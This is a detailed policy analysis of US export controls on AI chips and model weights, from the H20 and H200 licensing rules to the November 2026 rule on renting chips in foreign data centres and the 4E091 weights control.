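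TPP = 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370

Performance density = 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP was about 1 per cent below 2,400, the level it would have reached at 150 trillion operations per second and at which it would have come under 3A090.b. Its density was 9 per cent below the limit of 3.2 that applies to slower chips. Nvidia therefore did not even have to notify BIS.

The chip needed its large die to avoid the restrictions. A chip of the same speed would have needed a notification if its die were 740 mm² or smaller, and a full licence at 400 mm² or smaller. The rules are stricter for smaller dies because they cost less to make, so a buyer can afford more chips of the same speed.

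With link speed gone from the rule, Nvidia also gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s links. The table compares the main chips.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,400 | Yes | Yes |
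| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

### Why a slow chip can generate text quickly

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth, so it moves data between its processor and memory faster. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model can write text, because the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each new token.

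A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up 70 gigabytes. With a single user, a chip must read all the parameters from memory for each token, which takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 17.5. The arithmetic for that token, at 2 operations per parameter, takes the H100 about 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.5. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading from memory, and the H20 produces up to 57 tokens a second, compared with up to 48 for the H100.

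The H20 loses this advantage when it serves many people at once. A chip can read the weights once and use them to write the next token for every user in a group, known as a batch. The reading time stays the same, but the arithmetic grows with the number of users. In this example, the H20 is faster up to about 43 users. With 200 users, it would take about 95 milliseconds per token for each user, while the H100 would still take 21.

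The H20 again has the advantage in long conversations. To avoid repeating work, the chip stores results for all the earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads them back for each new one. The cache is different for every user, so batching does not reduce the reading. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for the cache and the H100 has 10, which limits how many long conversations each can handle.

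The published comparisons fit this account. In *Ban the H20*, a guest article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala puts the H20's peak output 20 per cent above the H100's, and its delay between tokens 25 per cent lower at small batch sizes. The H20's memory bandwidth is about 18 per cent higher, so the gain in output is roughly what one would expect if memory were the constraint. IFP also says the H20 is 20 per cent faster at inference, but its claim is too broad because it doesn't specify a workload, and a busy service answering short questions would generally do better with H100s.

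IFP argued in April 2025 that export controls had not caught up with the growing role of inference in developing new models. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. IFP described this as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI computing cluster, based on the number of chips. If Colossus's chips were all H100s, the orders would equal roughly one Colossus by TPP (about 195,000 H100s) and more than seven by memory bandwidth (about 1.5 million H100s). The size of the orders therefore differs by a factor of nearly eight depending on which of these two measures the government uses.

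### Controls on memory and on the H20

BIS first restricted fast memory in December 2024, with a rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. A stack needed a licence if its bandwidth density was more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its area. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says that month's rules were meant to impair China's ability to produce advanced chips for AI.

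The control applied to memory sold separately but not to memory already packaged with a processor, so a seller needed a licence to send China a stack of HBM but not to send an H20 with 96 gigabytes of it attached. This made some sense if the aim was to hold back Chinese chipmakers, because Huawei could attach a loose stack to its own processor, whereas the memory in an H20 came with a processor that Nvidia had slowed down. It made much less sense as a limit on China's capacity for inference. The rule was late even for its main purpose, because news of the plan had leaked nearly six months earlier and, according to IFP, Huawei had stockpiled a year's supply.

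IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could restrict any data-centre AI chip packaged with memory that would need a licence on its own, or it could add memory bandwidth to the chip limits. The first would reuse an existing definition, but it would cover nearly every AI chip with modern memory, however slow its processor. The second would let BIS choose a level and change it later, but bandwidth adds up across chips as arithmetic speed does. Two A100s together have as much as one H20, so BIS would probably need a density limit for bandwidth too.

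The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 without changing the published limits. It told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Its stated reason was that buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer, which a separate restriction on use forbids. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. Memory bandwidth had become a reason to restrict a processor, but the government had set this out in a notice to one company and had published no figure for other designers to check.

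The restriction effectively lasted only a few months. The H20 still needed a licence, but in July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August it began to issue them after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. Sellers still need a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them, if the chip has:

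- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

DRAM is a computer's ordinary working memory, and HBM is one form of it. The H200 meets both conditions comfortably, with a TPP of 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a per cent under the limit, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. BIS set these limits to fit chips that were already on sale, whereas Nvidia had adapted its chips to the earlier limits after those rules came out.

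BIS had now added the measure its critics wanted, but in a looser rule. The H200 has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the H20 and nearly seven times its arithmetic speed. Nine months after stopping sales of the H20, the government had created a way to export a chip that was better at both training and inference.

The volume condition limits a product's total exports rather than the performance of each chip. The seller must show that the combined TPP of the product's exports to China and Macau will not exceed half the combined TPP of the units shipped to customers for use in the United States since launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers by the date of its application, it could export up to 500,000. The calculation is separate for each product, so the condition does not cap the total computing power China can buy. It does remove the incentive to make a special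 version for China, because a chip with no American sales has an export allowance of zero. BIS also restricts the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

The applicant must also report link speed, memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. These checks make it harder to sell a chip that is faster than the speed listed on its data sheet.

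The definition of memory bandwidth is broad, but designers could still keep some of a chip's memory traffic out of the count. The definition covers all traffic between the processor and DRAM, wherever the memory is, unless that traffic already counts towards link speed. A designer could therefore connect more memory through the chip's external links, whose speed the rule doesn't cap, although BIS would see the link speed and could refuse the licence. The definition also excludes SRAM, which is memory built into the processor and is much faster than DRAM. The American company Groq built its first inference chip with SRAM and no DRAM, so the chip's memory bandwidth under this definition would be zero.

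Few chips shipped at first. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, after Beijing began approving imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, and thought that Chinese-made chips had already taken the market. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November 2026 BIS rule does not include a change to the H200 policy.

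### Evasion or compliance

Somala describes the H800 as a way of circumventing the rules, and IFP lists legal sales of such chips among the failures of export policy. CSET, however, points out that Nvidia designed its Chinese chips legally. Companies can infer from a published limit what they may sell, and BIS wanted narrow controls that would not "unduly interfere with commercial trade". On this view, a chip just below the limit complies with the rules and is no cause for suspicion.

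The comparison with a speed limit works only if the chip rule also limits what causes the danger. A car at 49 miles an hour is slightly less dangerous than one at 51 because speed itself is dangerous. The H800 differed from the H100 mainly in its links to other chips, and engineers can reduce the traffic between chips by arranging the work differently. BIS's finding that such chips were nearly as good for training is strong evidence that the 2022 rule failed, even though nobody broke it.

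The H20 is a better example for defenders of published limits. Nearly seven H20s are needed to match the arithmetic of one H100, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s at the same efficiency. The 2023 rule therefore made training considerably more expensive, which was its main aim. But BIS had also mentioned the "development and deployment" of AI models among its concerns, and deployment is inference, for which the H20 was sometimes better than the chip it replaced. The rule therefore largely failed to limit inference.

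Sellers will predictably cut whichever measured feature their customers need least. Nvidia even gave the H20 more memory than the H100 had. A regulator should therefore judge a limit by the best chip somebody could build within it, not by the chips already on the market. A vaguer test, such as whether a chip is "useful for advanced AI", would be harder to design around but would leave designers unsure which chips are allowed. The 2026 volume condition avoids part of this problem because it gives sellers a number while making a chip designed only for China worthless under the policy.

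Somala argues for banning chips quickly, because chips bought before a ban stay in use for years, especially for inference. But Somala also estimates in the same article that chips one generation old can deliver 60 to 70 per cent of a current chip's inference performance, and that China already had many of them. If so, banning one more chip model would slow the growth of China's inference capacity but leave its existing capacity in place.

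### One chip for training and inference

No single number on a data sheet separates training chips from inference chips, because the same chip can do both and each activity includes several kinds of work. The table shows what usually limits each kind.

| Work | Usual constraint |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Arithmetic, and links between chips |
| Reading a user's prompt | Arithmetic |
| Writing short answers for many users at once | Arithmetic |
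| Writing for a few users, or writing very long texts | Memory bandwidth |
| Reinforcement learning | Memory bandwidth when the model writes attempts, arithmetic when the developer updates the weights |

In pre-training, the chip processes many tokens together, so it can use each weight thousands of times after fetching it once. It can also process a prompt's tokens together, because they are all available from the start. But it has to generate a response one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Somala estimates that chips use 30 to 50 per cent of their arithmetic capacity in training but only about 10 per cent when they generate text.

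A low TPP limit therefore restricts training and some inference, but lets through chips that are good at long reasoning. A low limit on memory bandwidth would catch those chips, but also most training chips, since the H100 and H200 have fast memory too. Using both limits would restrict more uses, but still would not allow inference while preventing training. Training and inference also overlap in reinforcement learning, where a developer could use H20s to generate the model's attempts and faster chips to update the weights.

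Software can change which constraint matters on the same chip. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the key-value cache by more than 90 per cent. The chip then has less to read from memory, so its speed on short and medium-length texts depends more on arithmetic, which favours the H100 over the H20. Its speed on very long texts still depends on memory. If BIS had set a bandwidth limit by testing older models, that limit would have been less suitable for a model that uses this method.

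Chips' arithmetic speed is also growing faster than their memory bandwidth. By Somala's figures, arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years and bandwidth 1.6-fold, which compounds to about ninefold and 2.6-fold over four years. A new chip's TPP will therefore tend to overstate its advantage over an old one at writing long texts.

In its November 2026 rule on rented chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it is concerned about "training or running" advanced models, but it still sets the threshold in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 and an H200 count equally towards that threshold, although the H200's memory is about 40 per cent faster.

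## Limits on what chips are used for and who may rent them

Nvidia could redesign a chip within months to fit under a published limit, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has therefore added end-use controls, which require a licence because of what the buyer will do with a product, even if anyone else could buy it freely. Since the early 1990s, American exporters have similarly needed a licence for otherwise unrestricted goods if they know the goods will help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

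Companies can't avoid an end-use control by redesigning the product. But the exporter has to find out what the buyer intends, and the buyer may lie or later change its mind.

### The supercomputer rule

The first such control on computing for AI was part of the chip rule of 7 October 2022, whose full title, as given in BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), ends with the words "Supercomputer and Semiconductor End Use". Exporters needed a licence for a wide range of chips, including many below the speed limits, if they knew that the chips would go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defined a supercomputer as a computing system with both of these features:

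- a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second)
- a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less, about 1,180 cubic metres

The volume limit was meant to separate a single, tightly connected machine from many scattered servers. BIS gave the example of a rack measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, and exactly 400 of those fill the space. An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic, so roughly 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops, and at 32 chips to a rack they need only 47 racks. Taken literally, the definition therefore covers a fairly small AI data centre.

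It is less clear whether the supercomputer rule covers a particular cluster, partly because AI developers mostly train in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which the rule's definition doesn't mention. The Institute for Progress argued in April 2025 that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already broken the rule. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, each of which performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. That makes 137 petaflops, which is under the limit of 200. But the chip can also perform about 495 trillion operations per second in a shortened 32-bit format, which brings the cluster to roughly 1,000 petaflops, five times the limit. Whether the cluster exceeded the limit therefore depends on whether the shortened format counts as 32-bit arithmetic.

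The other reason is the word "system". A note to the definition describes thousands of closely coupled processors doing scientific and engineering work. A cluster built for one training run fits that description, but a cloud data centre that divides the same number of chips among hundreds of customers arguably contains hundreds of smaller systems. An operator could also space its racks so far apart that no 1,180 cubic metres held enough chips to meet the definition. This would take more land and longer cables, but the machines could still train a model together.

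The government relied on the supercomputer rule when it stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. The rule's bigger limitation for AI was that it applied only to machines in China and other embargoed places, so a Chinese company could use an equally large machine in Malaysia.

### Training for somebody else

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance about those foreign machines. It warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre company anywhere if they knew the company would use the chips to train AI models "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The guidance relied only on existing controls against helping with weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, and BIS reasoned that a trained model could serve either purpose.

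Training was the trigger, so a seller needed to know whether its customer's customer would train models or only run them. An H200 can do both, so the seller couldn't tell from the hardware. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, while a service for the public has busy and quiet hours and exchanges data with the outside world. The data centre's operator might notice these patterns once the chips are running, but the company that sold the chips months earlier had only a contract and a business plan to judge by.

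Even perfect information would leave some cases unsettled. Suppose a Chinese company rents 2,000 H200s in Malaysia to run a chatbot. Traffic falls at night, so the company uses the idle chips to fine-tune the chatbot on the day's conversations. That is training, but the company may not have planned it when the operator bought the chips. If the company instead uses the idle chips to generate synthetic data and trains on that data in China, the chips in Malaysia have only run a model, but they have helped train one.

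### Why renting was not exporting

A stronger rule on foreign data centres had to address BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014, which left rented computing power outside the export regulations. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, those opinions reflected a wider position that an export happened when somebody sent hardware or software abroad or let a person abroad download it. If a foreign customer only used software on an American server and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, nothing had been exported.

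This made sense when the law was mainly meant to stop a foreign power from taking a machine apart, copying it or putting it in a weapon, since a renter can do none of those things. But someone who wants to train a model needs the results of the computation, which can be delivered just as well over a network. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them.

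Chinese companies had another reason to rent chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company will use them. BIS restated this requirement on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore couldn't buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean firm. According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), an American agency was mapping these rentals by August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

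### How the November 2026 rule works

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the chips a renter uses and still does not classify renting as an export. It requires a licence to knowingly ship chips to a data centre that will supply a covered company with a "significant volume" of computing power. If the chips are already abroad when the data centre takes on such a customer, the owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale.

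The control covers chips above the limits in entry 3A090 and computers that contain them. American export law often exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but the new control has no such exemption, so it covers a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips. The H20 falls just below the 3A090 limits, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s without a licence under this control, even though they are good at running models.

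That matters because the rule states its purpose in two ways. In the summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop certain companies from using American chips "to train" advanced models. In the background section, its concern is with "training or running" them. (Both passages say "SI models", following Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The term does not limit the rule to AI that surpasses people, the usual meaning of "superintelligence".) The difference would have been decisive under the May 2025 guidance, but it matters much less under the new rule, because whether a licence is needed depends on how much computing power the customer gets.

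### Twelve million units of TPP

A volume is significant above 12,000,000 units of combined total processing performance (TPP). At about 15,800 for each H200, the number of chips is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760.

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. With Nvidia's newer B200s, at about 36,000 each, the threshold is around 330 chips. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 760 H200s running for a year (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) would perform

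760 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A company renting chips right at the American limit would need slightly more than a year to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need more than two years to train GPT-4 and about four and a half months to match the 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-R1. If it trained in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek largely did for V3, it could perform up to twice as many operations in the same time, because a chip's TPP is about the same at 8 bits as at 16.

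The threshold is therefore low enough to slow a developer trying to match the largest models, but it still allows useful training. If left unchanged, it will also become less restrictive over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the time needed to train a model like R1 will fall from four and a half months to about six weeks by the end of 2027.

The same 760 chips could instead run a model for customers. The model with 1.5 × 10¹¹ active parameters from the earlier examples needs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. If the chips ran it at 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity, which is typical for generating text, they would produce about 250,000 tokens a second, or some 22 million replies of 1,000 tokens a day. A Chinese travel company could easily need that much for a translation app.

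A capacity test is much easier to apply than the May 2025 guidance, because the operator can count what it has rented out and nobody has to know whether the chips are training a model or running one. But the travel company needs a licence just as a military contractor would. BIS softens this by reviewing applications case by case, whereas under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register it presumes that it will refuse exports to companies headquartered in China, even if they would use the chips elsewhere. The reviewing official will still have to ask what the renter wants the chips for, but will have an application to work from.

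The threshold also measures computing speed, not total computing. A customer who rents 7,600 H200s for five weeks exceeds it, while one who rents 750 for ten years does not, despite getting about ten times as much computing.

### Linked data centres

An operator could try to stay under the threshold by putting 700 chips in each of several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether those sites would count as linked, and whether to keep the computing they sell to Chinese customers separate from the rest.

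This works best against a single large training run, whose sites must constantly exchange results. It works less well against inference. A company could rent 700 H200s from each of four unrelated operators and have each site write synthetic data or attempts at reinforcement-learning problems. The sites would only send finished text to the company and would never need to communicate with one another, so it is hard to see how they would be a unified whole. The company would have 2,800 chips, nearly four times the threshold, and no operator would necessarily know about the other three.

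It is also unclear whether an operator should count customers at one site together or separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to supplying "companies" in its summary but "an entity" in its background section. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H200s in the same building, their combined 800 chips are above the threshold, but each firm's 400 are far below it. Counting them together is the safer reading for an operator, and it stops one firm from staying under the threshold by renting through two shell companies. But it would also make a small customer's access depend on who else was renting there. Morrison Foerster lists how capacity is added up among the main points companies should consider commenting on.

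### Who the customer is and what the seller knows

The headquarters test applies to Macau and more than 20 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. It covers any company that is headquartered in one of these places or has a parent company there, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Malaysian subsidiary. It also covers indirect access through an intermediary. Nationality and office location don't matter, so the control doesn't cover an American bank's Shanghai branch or a Singapore company that was founded by Chinese engineers and has no parent company headquartered in China.

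A company's headquarters is easier to check than what it uses chips for, but a company can move its headquarters. A Chinese start-up may leave the scope of the rule if it makes a Singaporean company its ultimate parent and moves its managers to Singapore, even if its researchers and investors stay the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres and exporters to check for direct or indirect "ownership or control", which is broader than the headquarters test. A large Chinese shareholding would then be a reason to ask more questions, but it would not necessarily mean that a licence is required.

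The exporter's duty depends on its "knowledge" when it ships the chips. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out. A server maker that sells 5,000 H200s to a new company with one Chinese client and no other visible business can't defend itself by saying that it never asked. But the maker might reasonably not know that an established cloud company will sign a Chinese customer next year. In that case the duty falls on the cloud company, which knows who its customers are.

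The table applies these tests to some examples. Each assumes that the parties know the facts.

| Case | Licence needed under the control? |
|---|---|
| Beijing company rents 800 H200s in Malaysia to train a model | Yes |
| The same company rents them only to run a chatbot | Yes |
| It rents 700 for five years | No |
| It rents 700 at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| It rents 700 at each of two unconnected sites | Apparently no |
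| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company rents 800 | Yes |
| Shanghai branch of an American bank rents 800 | No |
| Beijing company rents 10,000 in Texas | No |

The last case arises because the rule is an export control. BIS describes it as covering data centres "wherever located", but it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Nvidia's sale of a chip to a data centre in Texas is none of these.

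### Recommender systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems" because "these functions do not pose the same national security threat". Online shops and social media companies, for example, use these systems to predict what a person will want to buy or watch and to rank the options. Large platforms need many chips for this, so without the exemption the threshold would have covered a lot of ordinary commerce.

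The exemption depends on what a system is used for, a question the capacity test had avoided. It is easy to apply to older recommenders, which are specialised programs that can't do much besides ranking. But a company can also build a recommender from a large language model. Suppose a Chinese online shop takes an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on customers' purchases and rents 1,000 H200s in Thailand to run it. If the model only returns a ranked list of products, its function is plainly commercial recommendation, so the exemption should apply even though the model may still be able to write computer code.

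Next, the shop lets customers talk to the model. It recommends a tent, answers a question about camping in the rain and drafts a complaint to the delivery company. The same chips now do both recommendation and general chatbot work, often in the same conversation. If recommendation takes up the equivalent of 600 of the 1,000 chips and an operator may subtract it, the remaining 400 are under the threshold. If the exemption covers only systems that do nothing but recommend, all 1,000 count. The second reading is easier to enforce because an operator can't see inside its customers' conversations, but many shops would lose the exemption as they add chatbots.

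Training the recommender raises a harder problem, because the shop might use its rented chips to train a much more capable language model and say, truthfully, that it will use the model to rank products. The finished weights can be copied to another data centre in minutes and put to any use. An exemption for running a recommender carries less risk than one for training it, because running it produces only rankings. But if BIS had limited the exemption to inference, operators would again have had to distinguish inference from training.

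Some of the companies with the best claim to the exemption are among those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has most reason to watch. ByteDance, for example, runs one of the world's largest recommenders and develops advanced language models. The stated reason for the exemption is also questionable, because BIS names "weaponized disinformation" among the threats it wants to prevent, and a social media recommender determines which posts millions of people see.

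### Objections so far

BIS issued the 132-page rule as an interim final rule, which took effect without the usual prior notice and comment (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after operators had to start complying. One argument for taking comments afterwards is that announcing a limit in advance gives buyers time to get around it, as Huawei did when it stockpiled memory before the 2024 controls. But nobody outside the government could point out problems such as the mixed recommender before the definitions became law.

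The drafting was also unusual, because BIS attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Lawyers have questioned how the rule treats earlier deployments. Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a law-firm note, reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 had told bona fide operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the chips they had. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".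 Operators who relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to resist any suggestion that they had been breaking the law.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), Singapore's ministries were consulting companies about the effect on their business and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws.

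The most serious objection is that the rule leaves out data centres in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that these data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The group expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Nvidia Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If those are B200s, the central estimate is 180 times the threshold that applies abroad, and the low end is 30 times.

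The gap may be less serious than it looks. Some of ByteDance's American rentals may serve TikTok's American business, in which it still owns 19.9 per cent, rather than its AI research. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, suggested in May 2026 that Chinese companies mostly prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. If that is right, American officials may learn more from a Chinese training run in Texas than from one in Malaysia, and could intervene faster. But the rule has also made renting in Malaysia harder, which gives Chinese companies a new reason to rent in the United States despite the scrutiny. Export controls can do little to prevent this, because the chips never leave the country.

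## Rules that name model weights or methods

The weights of a model trained in a Texan data centre can leave the country in minutes, even if the chips stay in Texas. In January 2025 BIS wrote an export control on model weights. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes it as the first of its kind.

### The control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added an entry, 4E091, to the US list of controlled goods. The entry covered the weights of closed-weight models "trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'".

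The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out weights because they are the hardest part of a model for outsiders to reproduce. Developers often publish a model's design, or rivals work it out, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Having the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons. BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ partly because government experts expected models of that size to make weapons much easier to develop. The weights of smaller models were also already stored around the world, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing.

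Under the rule, nobody could export these weights to arms-embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 partner countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips that the United States controlled. It did not restrict access over a network, so a customer who couldn't receive the weights could still ask the model questions.

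The entry explained how to count training operations more precisely than any of the laws on developers did. It included fine-tuning and left out collecting and curating data, and a technical note derived the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If that other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations that trained it, which the European Commission leaves out.

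In the earlier example, a closed teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP used 10²³ FLOP to generate data for a student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under 4E091, the student's total would be about 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is enough to bring it under the control and about 20 times the total under the Commission's method. But if only 9 per cent of the student's training had used the teacher's data, the developer would have added nothing to the student's own 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

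### Why published weights were exempt

The control did not apply to weights a developer had published. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small firms build products such as translation tools on open models, and independent researchers use them to study safety.

A developer that wanted to sell its weights to a Brazilian bank would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have refused. Under the exemption, the same developer could have posted the weights online without a licence for anyone to download, including the Chinese companies that the rule was mainly meant to block. BIS could rely on commercial incentives to make this rare, since a company seldom wants to give away a model it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on.

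Extending the control to published weights would also have raised a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### A limit tied to the best open-weight model

Once a strong model is available to everyone, nobody has much reason to steal a weaker one. BIS therefore added a clause that would have freed some closed models from the controls as open ones improved. It excluded any model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the most advanced open-weight model.

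Call that number *N*. The control then applied to a closed model only if

training operations ≥ the larger of 10²⁶ and *N*.

The clause had no effect while *N* was below 10²⁶. If a laboratory anywhere in the world had published a model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the limit would have risen to that number without any change to the text of the rule. This is an unusual way to keep a threshold current, because publishing the model both raises the threshold and makes the old one pointless.

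Exporters could not simply have calculated *N* themselves, however. They had to rely on guidance from BIS or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify their model. The limit could change without a new rule, but companies would have had to wait for officials to work out the new value.

In the first of two difficult stages, officials would have needed to measure the best open-weight model by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". The clause doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or how to weight them, which matters if one open model leads in mathematics and another in biology. It also doesn't specify how long a model may reason before it answers, which heavily affects a reasoning model's score.

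Officials would then have had to convert the score into a number of operations. This means estimating the compute needed for a training run that nobody has carried out, since the developer of the open model may have used better or worse methods than the best published ones. When Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ for *N* could mean a true value anywhere from 9 × 10²⁵ to 4.4 × 10²⁶, so officials could not have been sure that the limit had moved at all.

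BIS also described the exclusion in two different ways. In its explanation of the rule, it promised to free closed models that were "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model. The entry itself compares numbers of operations, and the two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose *N* is 2 × 10²⁶:

| Closed model | Operations | Compared with the best open model | Test in BIS's explanation | Test in the entry |
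|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained inefficiently | 3 × 10²⁶ | Weaker | Free | Controlled |
| Trained with secret, better methods | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Stronger | Controlled | Free |

The second case is the worrying one, and BIS had reason to expect it, since it noted in the same document that proprietary methods let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. In that case, the entry would have exempted from control the kind of model the rule was written to protect.

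Another sentence in the rule made this more likely over time. To give companies certainty, BIS specified that *N* "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Otherwise, a better training method could have brought a freed model back under control after its developer had already shipped the weights abroad. The limit could therefore only rise. If *N* reached 3 × 10²⁶, a developer could later use much better methods to train a far stronger model with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations and export it freely.

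### Models built on other models

For a closed model, later training added to the total. BIS was more lenient with models built on published weights, so that companies could adapt them. Such a model stayed outside the control unless the additional training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of *N*. A quarter of *N* becomes the larger amount once *N* passes 10²⁶, so the allowance would have started to grow at the same point as the main limit.

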